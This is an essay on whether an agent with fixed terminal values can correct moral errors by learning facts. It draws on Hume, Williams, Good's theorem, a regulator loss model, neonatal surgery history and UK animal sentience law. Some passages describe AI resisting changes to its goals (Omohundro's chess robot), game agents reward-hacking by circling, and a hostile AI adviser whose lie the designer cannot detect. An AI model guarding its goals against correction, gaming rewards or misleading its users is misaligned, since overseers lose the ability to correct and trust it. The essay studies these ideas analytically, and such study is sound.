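# How far learning facts can correct moral errors when an agent's values stay fixed

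## Fixed values, changing beliefs and the kinds of moral error

A person can reach a wrong moral verdict because she is mistaken about an ordinary matter of fact. For example, a voter might support the death penalty only because she wants fewer people to be murdered and believes that executions deter murderers. If she then looks into the evidence and becomes convinced that executions deter nobody, she will turn against the death penalty, although she wants exactly what she wanted before. The example works whether or not executions actually deter murder. Philosophers often use capital punishment this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) does in a passage on moral disputes that arise from disputes about facts.

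How much of an agent's moral error can learning correct if the agent's ultimate values never change? An agent here is any person or machine that acts on goals. The core of this question dates back at least to David Hume, who wrote about it in 1739. It now also matters for AI, because some researchers expect that a superintelligence, an AI with intellectual abilities far beyond any human's, might know nearly everything and still keep its original goals. That prospect is much less alarming if most moral mistakes are mistakes of fact than if most are mistakes about what matters.

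### Ends, means and facts

A terminal value, which many philosophers call a "final value" or "final goal", is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something the agent values because it believes it leads to what it values for its own sake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. Within hours it came to value its queen above its knights, but only as a help towards winning, and it will sacrifice the queen whenever doing so wins the game. People value money in the same way. Someone might want money for a holiday, the holiday to relax, and relaxation to feel good, but she can give little further reason for wanting to feel good.

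Petersen sets aside whether AlphaZero "really" values anything. He counts a system as having a value if its internal processing steers its behaviour towards some outcome in the right way, and that is enough for judging what a powerful machine will do.

Petersen also explains why experience can revise instrumental values. The instruction "gather the purple berries" carries the hypothesis that purple berries are nourishing. If they turn out to be poisonous, the animal loses its reason to follow the instruction. A terminal value carries no such hypothesis about a further end. The voter's approval of executions was instrumental in this way, while the example assumes that her wish for fewer murders was terminal.

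A non-moral fact is a fact that one can state without saying what is good, bad, right or wrong. If executions leave the murder rate unchanged, that is a non-moral fact. If most citizens of a country think executions are wrong, that is also a non-moral fact, because it concerns only what they think. A non-moral fact can still completely decide a moral question. Some words, such as "cruel", both describe and condemn. To state the non-moral facts about a cruel prison, one has to say what the guards do and what the prisoners feel.

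### Three sources of moral error

Moral error comes from false beliefs, faulty reasoning from principles the agent already accepts, or wrong values. A voter reasons badly if she knows that executions deter nobody and believes the state may kill only to save lives, but keeps voting for executions because she has never connected the two. A man with wrong values might have every fact right and reason impeccably, yet want executions because he enjoys the thought of certain people dying, so statistics about murder rates would not change his mind.

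A factual moral error is a wrong verdict that would disappear if the agent's non-moral beliefs were corrected. A value error is one that would remain even if all those beliefs were true. Faulty reasoning belongs with the factual errors, because it is a non-moral fact that a principle and certain facts together imply a verdict, and one can state it without endorsing the principle. An agent with no false or missing non-moral beliefs would therefore know what its own principles imply. The difference between faulty reasoning and ignorance of the world still matters in practice, because more data will not help a voter who has never put two of her thoughts together. She needs to think, and a highly intelligent machine presumably needs less help with that than she does.

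The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other causes of moral error, including self-interest (people resist a moral view that would put them in the wrong), prejudice, lack of imagination and, following David Brink, too little systematic reflection. These are better understood as causes of the errors above than as further kinds of error. Self-interest can keep a farmer believing that his animals feel nothing, or it can stop him from thinking the matter through. He may also simply not care, and these three cases can be very hard to tell apart from the outside.

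### Desire and judgment in Hume, Williams and Stevenson

The classic account of how beliefs govern desires comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argues that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, cannot be true or false because it does not represent anything. A man's anger no more describes the world than his thirst or his height does. Reason can therefore fault a passion only through a judgment that comes with it, which Hume thinks happens in two cases. Sometimes a passion supposes the existence of something that does not exist, as when a villager hates her neighbour for being a witch. Sometimes a person misjudges causes and effects and chooses means that are insufficient for the end, as when a voter backs executions to prevent murder.

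In both cases the remedy is a corrected belief. Hume writes that he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but once he is convinced that it does not, "my longing ceases". Likewise, an action he willed only as a means becomes indifferent to him once he learns that it does not work. Even when a passion rests on a false belief, he insists, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". Calculation works the same way. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay his debt, and if he adds wrongly, he misjudges what his payment will do.

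Hume held that reason cannot condemn a passion that involves no false belief and no mistake about means, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on his finger. So on his theory, learning can correct factual errors but not errors of value, which reason cannot even identify as errors. This conclusion depends on his premise that passions represent nothing, which philosophers who think that moral truths can be learned have reason to reject.

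Hume was also too optimistic about people. He says that passions yield "without any opposition" the moment we see the mistake, but plenty of people go on hoarding money long after they have any use for it, and the point about self-interest suggests that many will resist correction. His claim fits an ideally consistent agent better than a human being.

Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* sharpens the account with the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin when it is petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has, and though drinking it would be rational relative to his false belief. The man's desire can be described in two ways. If it is a desire to drink what is in this bottle, it depends on the false belief and disappears with it. If it is a desire to drink gin, nothing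 is wrong with the desire, and he was only mistaken in thinking that this bottle would satisfy it. Once he learns it is petrol, he puts the bottle down, still wanting gin. For an agent with frozen values, meaning terminal values that do not change whatever the agent learns, every successful moral correction has to work this way.

Williams warned against treating a person's motivations as "statically given". Someone may look forward to a development because he has never properly imagined it, then lose the desire once he has a concrete sense of what it would involve. Deliberation can also make a vague desire more specific, as when a person who wants entertainment works out what would make for an entertaining evening.

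Judging from Williams's own examples, I think an agent with frozen values can do more of this than one might expect, if losing a desire through imagination often comes down to discovering a false expectation. The man wanted a feeling that he expected the new life to give him. An agent with a fixed wish to be entertained can also work out what counts as entertainment, though it is then filling in its value as much as discovering a fact, and two agents with the same vague value might fill it in differently. But imagining something accurately and in full cannot make the frozen agent stop wanting it for its own sake.

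The mid-twentieth-century American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson similarly distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when what they want or favour cannot all come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his examples. John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous; John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. In a wage dispute, a union and a company disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford, but also about whether wages should go up. Stevenson thought that nearly all moral disputes mix the two kinds of disagreement. The negotiators' moral dispute would remain open if they agreed on every fact but still had divergent aims, and it would end if their aims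 came to coincide, even if some facts were still in doubt.

Attitudes also determine which disputed beliefs are relevant to the disagreement, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 summary* of his essay on ethical disagreement. Hume had made the same point about single agents, arguing that knowing one thing causes another cannot concern us if we are indifferent to both. Learning that workers are suffering changes the mind of a negotiator who cares about them, but at most helps an indifferent negotiator predict when they will strike.

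### Why a superintelligence might keep its terminal values

Humans do seem to change their terminal values sometimes. The argument that an advanced AI would not do so comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who held that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical scores they use to rank outcomes. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he describes a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

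Let U be the robot's present utility function and U′ the proposed one. The robot predicts what will happen if it acts on U′ from now on and what will happen if it keeps acting on U, then scores both futures by U, the only standard it has. Because a robot acting on U chooses whatever it expects to do best by U, the future in which it acts on U′ cannot score higher, other things being equal. This holds even if U′ is morally better, because U gives no weight to moral improvement.

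A robot may have reason to change its goals when other agents reward or punish it for the goals it has. Omohundro allows that a very poor system might accept payment for taking on a marketer's goals, and that a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed. Even then, the system judges the change by its old goals, and there is no reason to expect the new ones to be morally better.

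Petersen gives a separate argument about what learning is. Learning means adjusting something in response to error, and error requires a standard. If a system adjusts a supposedly terminal value to meet some further standard, that standard was its terminal value all along. If it has no further standard, the change isn't learning, just as a change caused by a blow to the head isn't. To avoid this conclusion, Petersen proposes building a complex, learnable value out of many simpler ones. A fixed goal can also refer to something the agent has yet to discover, such as what people want, and then learning can correct much more.

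None of this shows which values a superintelligence would have at the start. The usual place to begin is the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. The thesis implies that such a machine is possible, not that it is likely. It is compatible with values that drift, so the case for bad values that stay fixed also needs Omohundro's argument.

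In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis against several philosophers who dispute it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine better than us at all reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and could see that paperclips are not a worthwhile goal. Dung accepts that the machine would have this ability but denies that this would motivate it to act morally. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. Peter Railton's objection seems to me harder to dismiss.

 

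Railton suspects that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to the world in general depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a bad superintelligence is possible, but we should not expect one by default. Dung distinguishes understanding morality from caring about it, but this answers Railton only if machines actually learn to understand morality without learning to care about it.

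Dung offers some evidence that a capable system could have almost any goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect a reward that engineers define, and engineers can train it to excel at collecting almost any reward, including silly ones. Video-game programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because the circles earned points. Dung treats the reward as the system's terminal goal, which is contestable, and he leaves open whether a system could become as broadly skilled as a superintelligence by training on any reward. He also doubts how far the argument extends to systems that learn in other ways. Fixed terminal values are therefore a hypothesis about future machines, with a decent argument behind it for agents that already have a definite goal.

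### What counts as improvement

Suppose an agent keeps its terminal values but replaces its false non-moral beliefs with true ones and learns the non-moral facts it was missing. How much closer do its choices come to the right ones, and which wrong choices remain?

We can't tell whether learning facts has corrected an agent's moral errors by looking at how well the agent does by its own standard. A paperclip maximiser that learns better metallurgy does better by its own standard, but nobody else benefits. Williams's example can be reversed to show the same thing. A man who wants to poison his neighbour reaches for a jar that he believes holds arsenic, but it holds sugar. If his belief is corrected, he does better by his own standard because he then finds the arsenic.

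Improvement therefore means improvement by the correct values, if they exist and someone can establish what they are. Otherwise, it means improvement by the values that the assessor, the person judging the agent, endorses on reflection. Assessors differ, so one may count a change as progress and another may count it as a loss. The standard is the assessor's values applied to the actual facts, not her present verdicts, because she may hold the same false belief about the death penalty as the voter did.

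## A simple model of what an informed agent with fixed values gains

An agent that never changes its terminal values can still expect to do better by learning, at least by its own standard. In 1967, the British mathematician I. J. Good published a proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. A coherent agent, in this sense, assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them correctly when evidence comes in, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the act's utilities weighted by those probabilities. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved the result in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), sixty years after his death.

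### Good's theorem, and whose gain it guarantees

Suppose an official must decide whether to close a village well that she thinks has a 30% chance of contamination. She wants what the villagers want. An open well is worth 10 to them if the water is clean and −20 if it is contaminated, and a closed well is worth 0 either way. Leaving the well open has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so without more information she leaves it open.

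Now someone offers her a free and perfectly accurate test. If the water is clean, she will leave the well open, which is worth 10. If it is contaminated, she will close it, which is worth 0. Her expected value before she sees the result is therefore 0.7 × 10 = 7. The test is worth 6 to her, and all of that gain comes from the case in which the result changes what she does.

A less accurate test is worth less to her. If it detects 80% of contaminated wells and raises a false alarm at 10% of clean ones, she will close the well if there is an alarm and leave it open otherwise, with an expected utility of 5.1. She will sometimes close a clean well, but Good's theorem is about the utility she expects before testing, by her own probabilities, so an unlucky result does not refute it.

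The general proof follows the same steps. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without it. So for each possible result, the best act given that result has at least as much expected utility as the old act. Averaged over all possible results, the old act's expected utility equals its expected utility today, so the informed agent can expect at least that much. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives a version for any set of choices and any utility function, and describes it as the agent trusting a more informed version of itself.

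The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the proof requires that the agent's act not affect which state the world is in, that the agent stick to its plans, and that its probabilities be mathematically well behaved. Other people's reactions can also spoil the gain, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. For example, if a survey reveals whose house will flood, nobody will sell that person insurance.

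Even when all the conditions hold, the agent's gain need not benefit anyone else. Suppose the official wants the villagers to fall ill, so that an open well is worth −10 to him if it is clean and 20 if it is contaminated. Without the test, opening the well has an expected utility of −1 for him, so he closes it and the villagers get 0. With the perfect test, he opens the well only when it is contaminated, which raises his expected utility by 6 and lowers the villagers' by 6.

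In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) give a medical example in which an AI only advises. A designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%. Each correct treatment counts as 1 and each mistaken one as −1, so with no further information the best policy is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. The designer then lets the AI use an attribute that also splits the patients 40/60, and asks the AI how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, a truthful AI raises the payoff to 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI can instead claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This fits the known overall rate of 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie and treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, for a payoff of −0.6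 per patient.

### How much loss learning removes

Most agents are neither devoted to the right outcome nor opposed to it, but respond too weakly or too strongly to morally important facts. The following model is an illustration, not a published result, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real agent.

Suppose a regulator sets the legal limit for a new chemical. Let θ be the right limit minus the usual limit for chemicals of its type. If θ is negative, the chemical is more toxic than most and its limit should be lower than usual. Once an assessor's values are settled, θ depends only on what the chemical does to people, which is a non-moral fact. Before anyone studies the chemical, θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², so its average squared distance from 0 is σ².

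The regulator aims at wθ + b instead of θ. The response weight w measures how strongly he responds to the fact, and its correct value is 1. The bias b shifts every limit by the same amount. The loss, judged by the correct values, is the squared distance between the limit he sets and θ.

A regulator with divided loyalties could end up with such aims. Suppose he gives equal weight to being close to θ and to being close to the limit that manufacturers want, which is 0.6 above the usual limit for every chemical. If he minimises the average of the two squared distances, he will choose the midpoint, 0.5θ + 0.3, so his w is 0.5 and his b is 0.3.

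Before the regulator learns θ, his best guess is that it is 0, so he sets the limit at b. His error is b − θ, and its square is b² − 2bθ + θ². The middle term averages to 0 because θ has a mean of 0, so his expected loss is b² + σ².

After learning θ, he sets the limit at wθ + b. His error is now b − (1 − w)θ, and by the same reasoning his expected loss is b² + (1 − w)²σ². The difference between the two losses is σ² − (1 − w)²σ² = w(2 − w)σ². Both losses include b², so learning θ does not reduce that part.

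With σ² = 1, the regulator with divided loyalties starts with a loss of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 and ends with 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, so learning removes more than two-thirds of his loss. The remaining 0.25 comes from his weak response and 0.09 from his bias. Further study of the chemical cannot reduce either, because he already knows everything relevant about it.

| Response weight w | Loss that learning removes | Loss that remains |
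|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | b² |
| 0.5 | 0.75σ² | b² + 0.25σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.19σ² | b² + 0.81σ² |
| 0 | 0 | b² + σ² |
| 2 | 0 | b² + σ² |
| −0.5 | −1.25σ² | b² + 2.25σ² |

A regulator with w = 1 responds to toxicity exactly as he should, and his only fault is that every limit is off by the same amount. At w = 0.1 he cares mostly about something else and sets nearly the same limit for a deadly chemical as for a mild one. At w = 0 he may know precisely how many people a chemical will kill, but this knowledge doesn't affect the limit he sets. Facts about human suffering likewise make no difference to what a paperclip maximiser does, unless the suffering affects the supply of paperclips.

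The regulator with w = 2 gives harm too much weight. When the limit should be one unit lower than usual, he makes it two units lower, so he misses by as much as if he had known nothing, but in the opposite direction. The regulator with w = −0.5 wants the harm, like the official who opened the contaminated well, and allows more of a chemical the more toxic it is. If he has no bias, his loss more than doubles when he learns the facts.

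These percentages depend on squaring the error. An unbiased regulator with w = 0.5 removes three-quarters of the loss by learning, because halving an error cuts its square to a quarter. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, that regulator would remove only half of it, and one with w = 0.1 only a tenth. The ranking of the agents would stay the same.

### Which facts the agent will look for

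So far we have assumed that the regulator is given the facts. Whether he would seek them out depends on how much they reduce his loss by his own standard, which is the squared distance between the limit he sets and his target, wθ + b. Before learning θ, he sets the limit at b and misses his target by wθ, so his expected loss is w²σ². After learning θ, he sets the limit at his target and his loss is zero. The information is therefore worth w²σ² to him, which is never negative, consistent with Good's theorem.

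The regulator values the information at w²σ². For any w between 0 and 1, this is less than the true gain, which is the loss the information removes by the correct values, w(2 − w)σ². The true gain is (2 − w)/w times the regulator's valuation. This ratio is 3 at w = 0.5 and 19 at w = 0.1, where the regulator values the information at 0.01σ² and the true gain is 0.19σ².

Suppose a toxicology study costs the equivalent of 0.05σ². The regulator with w = 0.1 won't commission it, and neither will any regulator with w below about 0.22. An agent that underweights a consideration therefore also under-investigates it, and makes mistakes that better information would have prevented. By definition these are partly factual moral errors, but one of the agent's values caused them, and the agent has no reason to correct them by itself. An outsider who gives the agent the study can do far more good than the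 agent's own interest in it would suggest.

Outside that range, the same formula implies that the zealot with w = 2 would value information at 4σ² even though it does nobody else any good. The regulator with w = −0.5 would value information at 0.25σ² even though it lets him do an extra 1.25σ² of harm.

Other formal work gives similar results. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that an agent facing a single decision always has an optimal policy that depends only on the observations it needs for its own objective. This generalises the case of w = 0. In the model in Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), an agent who starts out ignorant chooses how much effort to spend on learning the relevant fact. He stops where the burden of a little more effort equals his own expected gain from it, without counting his employer's gain.

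Ball and Gao also show that an employer can give the agent more reason to investigate by forbidding the decisions closest to the one he would make in ignorance. For example, a regulator barred from setting a limit near the usual one will probably get the limit badly wrong unless he investigates. Depending on how much effort investigating takes, the employer may even prefer an agent with a small bias to an unbiased one. The bias separates his favourite uninformed decision from hers, so she loses less by forbidding his.

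How far this applies to a superintelligence depends on how much effort it needs to get information. It might learn nearly everything with almost no effort, or learn a morally important fact for some other purpose. A machine with no concern for human pain could still study the human nervous system in order to predict or control people. It would then know all the relevant facts, and all of its remaining error would come from how it responds to them. The comparison also assumes that the agent and the assessor measure the effort of learning on the same scale, but an agent with enormous resources might investigate things it barely cares about.

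### An informed agent against a well-meaning ignorant one

The model shows when a regulator who knows the facts but has the wrong values does better than one who has the right values but doesn't know the facts. The well-meaning but ignorant regulator sets the limit at 0 and has an expected loss of σ². The informed regulator has a smaller expected loss whenever b² is less than w(2 − w)σ². With divided loyalties and σ² = 1, the informed regulator's expected loss is 0.34, compared with 1 for the ignorant one, so the public should prefer the informed regulator.

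If w = 1, the informed regulator wins as long as his bias is smaller than σ, the typical size of the surprise. At w = 0.5 his bias must be below 0.87σ, and at w = 0.1 below 0.44σ. If w is 0 or less, or 2 or more, he can't win at all.

Economists have studied this trade-off for decades as the problem of delegating to a biased expert, usually in models where the person in charge can also ask the expert for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that she does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that a biased expert distorts his advice by an order of magnitude more than he would distort the decision.

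They also point out that Dessein's main result need not hold when the size of the conflict depends on what only the expert knows. In the regulator model, this happens whenever w differs from 1, because the gap between the regulator's target and the right limit then changes with θ. Advice may then be better or worse than delegation.

In their own laboratory experiment, a manager chose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four states of the world held. The two wanted the same project in three of the states and had opposed preferences in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted the facts when they conflicted. When managers did delegate, they restricted the worker's options more tightly as conflict became more likely. Restricting options can keep much of the benefit of an expert's knowledge, but it does so by preventing him from acting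 on some of what he knows.

With an AI, a further difficulty is that nobody knows w for certain. Suppose an unbiased agent is equally likely to have w = 1 or w = −0.5. Its average w is 0.25, and an agent known to have exactly that weight would cut the loss from σ² to 0.56σ². But this agent's expected loss is the average of 0 and 2.25σ², which is 1.125σ², so the ignorant regulator does better. Handing over the decision lowers the expected loss only if the hostile case, w = −0.5, has a probability below about 44%.

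People also seem to be poor judges of how far an AI's choices match their own. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked subjects to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose for themselves than to what the model chose. Individual subjects also tended to expect the choice they would have made. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be closer to what people expect, but He and colleagues think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto them. In their theoretical model, which also uses squared loss, the loss from choosing without information equals the variance, and the loss from delegating equals the delegate's squared bias, so anyone who underestimates the bias will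 delegate too often.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a person willing to let an agent make every decision must regard its beliefs and values as almost perfectly aligned with her own, while delegating in a particular context can make sense despite serious misalignment. The regulator model gives a rough idea of why, since an agent with any bias will do worse than the ignorant regulator on questions where the facts vary too little for learning them to make up for b².

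In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She opens it, since it is worth 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not hold, but he values every payoff either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, with equal probability. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Bob's choices would bring Alice about 1.92. His extra knowledge almost makes up for his different values, but she should still decide for herself.

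### What the model leaves out

The regulator has one number to get right, but real decisions involve many considerations, and an agent may respond correctly to nine of them and ignore the tenth. If the ten were equally important and independent, the agent's losses would add up, and learning everything would remove 90% of the loss from ignorance. But considerations usually draw on the same money, land or time. The agent will then tend to take resources from the tenth to serve the other nine, which is how an objective that omits something important can do serious damage.

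The model also treats each decision as one of many, so bad limits average out against good ones, but an irreversible act gives no second chance. Good's theorem gives a reason to delay such an act, because information is useful only while the agent can still change its mind. But an agent with a small w undervalues delay just as it undervalues a study. If waiting for the facts means a loss of 0.05σ², the agent with w = 0.1 will act at once, even though waiting would have spared everyone else 0.19σ².

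Finally, an agent that understands the world better can usually do more in it, whereas the regulator can set the same limits after learning as before. Herrmann and colleagues call the set of decisions available to an agent its reach. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose only among three boxes, while Bob can also choose from two others that always yield a payoff. From the payoffs they list, the boxes available to Alice are worth about 0.67 on average, and those available to Bob about 1.9. If the extra boxes are good enough, Alice can gain by delegating to Bob even when he is trying to do as badly by her as he can. If they are bad enough, she should not delegate even to a Bob who shares her values.

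For an agent with imperfect values, greater reach can outweigh the gains from learning. Suppose the knowledge that the regulator with divided loyalties acquires also puts him in charge of four countries instead of one, each with the same limits to set. His loss per country falls from 1.09 to 0.34, but his total loss rises to 1.36. How bad that is depends on who would otherwise have set the limits in the other three countries. People there are better off with him than with ignorant but well-meaning regulators, whose loss would be 1 per country, but worse off by 0.34 per country than with well-informed regulators who have the right values.

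## Learning which beings can suffer

The regulator in the simple model knew that a chemical could harm people and had to learn only how much. People can also be wrong about whether a being can suffer at all. Suppose a cook wants to avoid suffering for its own sake but believes that crabs feel nothing, so she drops them live into boiling water. Then she becomes convinced that crabs feel pain. Her old value and her new belief together imply that she should kill crabs some other way or stop cooking them. She now has a duty to crabs, although what she ultimately cares about hasn't changed.

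A cook who wants only to avoid human suffering could learn the same fact and carry on as before. Even if she became an expert on the nerves of crabs, she would still give their pain no weight, so the knowledge would affect what she does only if it affected people, for example if her customers began to complain.

Until someone raises the question of crabs, nobody can tell from the two cooks' behaviour which value each holds, and the cooks may not know either. A person who has always assumed that only humans suffer has never had to choose between avoiding suffering and avoiding human suffering. An engineer who trained a machine under the same assumption could not tell from its behaviour which of the two goals it had learned.

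### Surgery on newborn babies

Newborns are human, so even the narrower value covers them. But many doctors operated on them with little or no anaesthesia until the 1980s. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from that decade on operations to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts soon after birth. In 77% of cases, the baby received either a muscle relaxant alone or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide. Muscle relaxants paralyse patients without dulling pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic, so many of these babies may have felt the operation without being able to move or cry.

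*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) tested a stronger regimen on 16 preterm babies who needed this operation. All 16 received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. To track the babies' response to surgery, the researchers measured adrenaline, noradrenaline, several other hormones, and blood glucose and lactate.

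The babies who got no fentanyl had much larger hormonal responses, and some of their stress hormones stayed high for up to 24 hours. They also needed more ventilator support and had more circulatory and metabolic complications. Sixteen babies is a very small number for judging complications, but a second trial supported the hormonal finding. Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988), in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*, randomised 36 newborns having other operations, and those given the anaesthetic gas halothane had lower peaks of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol.

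Neither trial could show directly that the babies felt pain. Surgery raises stress hormones even in adults who are unconscious under general anaesthesia. Babies cannot report what they feel, so doctors have to infer it from what older patients say about similar procedures, as *New techniques, new challenges* points out. A doctor who was certain that newborns felt nothing could have accepted every measurement in the 1987 trial and still had a good reason to use fentanyl, because the babies given it recovered better.

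Historians of the practice also disagree about which mistake led to it. One common account is that doctors believed for decades that newborns could not feel pain. But *Fetal Pain* reports that clinicians in the 1980s justified the practice by the risks of opiates rather than by evidence that babies could not feel pain, and Anand and colleagues likewise attributed the minimal anaesthetic regimen to worry about side effects. When Purcell-Jones and colleagues surveyed British paediatric anaesthetists in the late 1980s, most already thought that newborns felt pain, though few prescribed opioids for them after surgery. The more important correction may therefore have been about how dangerous anaesthesia was. That is also a non-moral fact, and these doctors did not need to be persuaded that a baby's pain matters.

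Still, their values may have played a part. Surgeons who worried about anaesthetising a frail adult did not usually paralyse him and operate without anaesthetic. If doctors had given a baby's possible pain as much weight as an adult's, somebody would probably have run a trial on sixteen babies well before 1987. Like the regulator with a low response weight, they had little reason of their own to commission the study.

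Professional bodies changed their views quickly after the trial. In the same year the American Academy of Pediatrics declared that doctors could now anaesthetise newborns fairly safely and should do so for surgery. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives much of the credit to Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. She made his case public, and his case seems to have moved people whom the hormone measurements had not. When de Lima and colleagues repeated the survey of anaesthetists in the mid-1990s, many more were prescribing opioids for newborns.

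Pain relief for smaller procedures changed less. According to *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, the protocol for a morphine trial, a baby in intensive care goes through about ten painful procedures a day, and staff provide specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time, even counting comforts such as skin-to-skin contact with the mother. Hartley and colleagues reported the trial in *The Lancet* in 2018. They had to stop after 31 babies because morphine was causing breathing problems, and they saw no sign that it relieved the pain. The old worry about side effects was therefore not simply an excuse, and doctors who know that a baby is suffering, and who care, may still lack a safe way to prevent it.

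### Crabs, octopuses and British law

Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects vertebrates. Ministers may extend it to an invertebrate only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animal can experience pain or suffering. This is very close to the first cook's reasoning, because the protection stays the same while which animals get it depends on a non-moral fact. However, the Act does not require ministers to add an animal that meets this condition.

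Defra, the government department responsible for animal welfare, commissioned the philosopher Jonathan Birch and four colleagues to review whether cephalopods (including octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps) met this test. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies.

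They assessed each group of animals against eight criteria. Three concern anatomy: whether the animal has nociceptors (nerve cells that detect damage), whether it has brain regions that integrate information from different sources, and whether the two are connected. Three concern behaviour under threat or injury: whether the animal weighs a threat against a possible reward, whether it protects itself in flexible ways, and whether it learns by association. The last two are whether anaesthetics or painkillers change how the animal responds to injury, and whether an injured animal behaves as though it values these drugs.

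Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment on octopuses illustrates the last criterion. She injected octopuses with dilute acid and confined them in a chamber they had previously preferred, and they avoided it afterwards. When she gave injured octopuses a local anaesthetic in a different chamber, they came to prefer that one, but uninjured octopuses given the drug did not come to prefer the chamber where they received it. A simple reflex would not produce this pattern, since the animal has to connect a place with relief and later choose it.

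Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that each group met each criterion. They counted high or very high confidence on at least seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on at least five as strong, and on at least three as substantial.

| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
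| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the lowest grade |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

Low scores in the table reflected a shortage of research, and Schnell et al. found the same pattern when they updated the evidence on cephalopods. Birch and colleagues never had high confidence that a group lacked one of the properties. Biologists have barely studied penaeid shrimps for signs of sentience, although most farmed shrimps are penaeids. Birch and colleagues therefore advised protecting all cephalopods and decapods. They argued that the law already generalises this way for vertebrates, covering all of them on evidence largely from a few laboratory species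 such as rats.

Counting criteria is a rough method. Nicola Clayton notes in her foreword to the review that an animal could learn simple associations without being sentient, whereas an injured animal that seeks out painkillers is persuasive evidence by itself. She also suspects that the two criteria about drugs are correlated. If so, an octopus that meets seven criteria provides fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence. But the scheme isn't meant to yield a probability, and it served its purpose of showing ministers whether the evidence was good enough to act on.

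Ministers accepted the finding. The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all vertebrates except humans, all cephalopods and all decapods, and lets ministers add other invertebrates. It set up a committee that can report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to a policy's effects on the welfare of animals as sentient beings. Ministers must respond to each report within three months, not counting parliamentary recesses. The Act created no offence. The committee's recommendations must also respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, and discoveries about animal minds would not change that requirement. *UK declares shellfish sentient but with "no direct impact" on industry*, an article by campaigners at Surge, reports the animal welfare minister's assurance that fishing and catering businesses would be unaffected.

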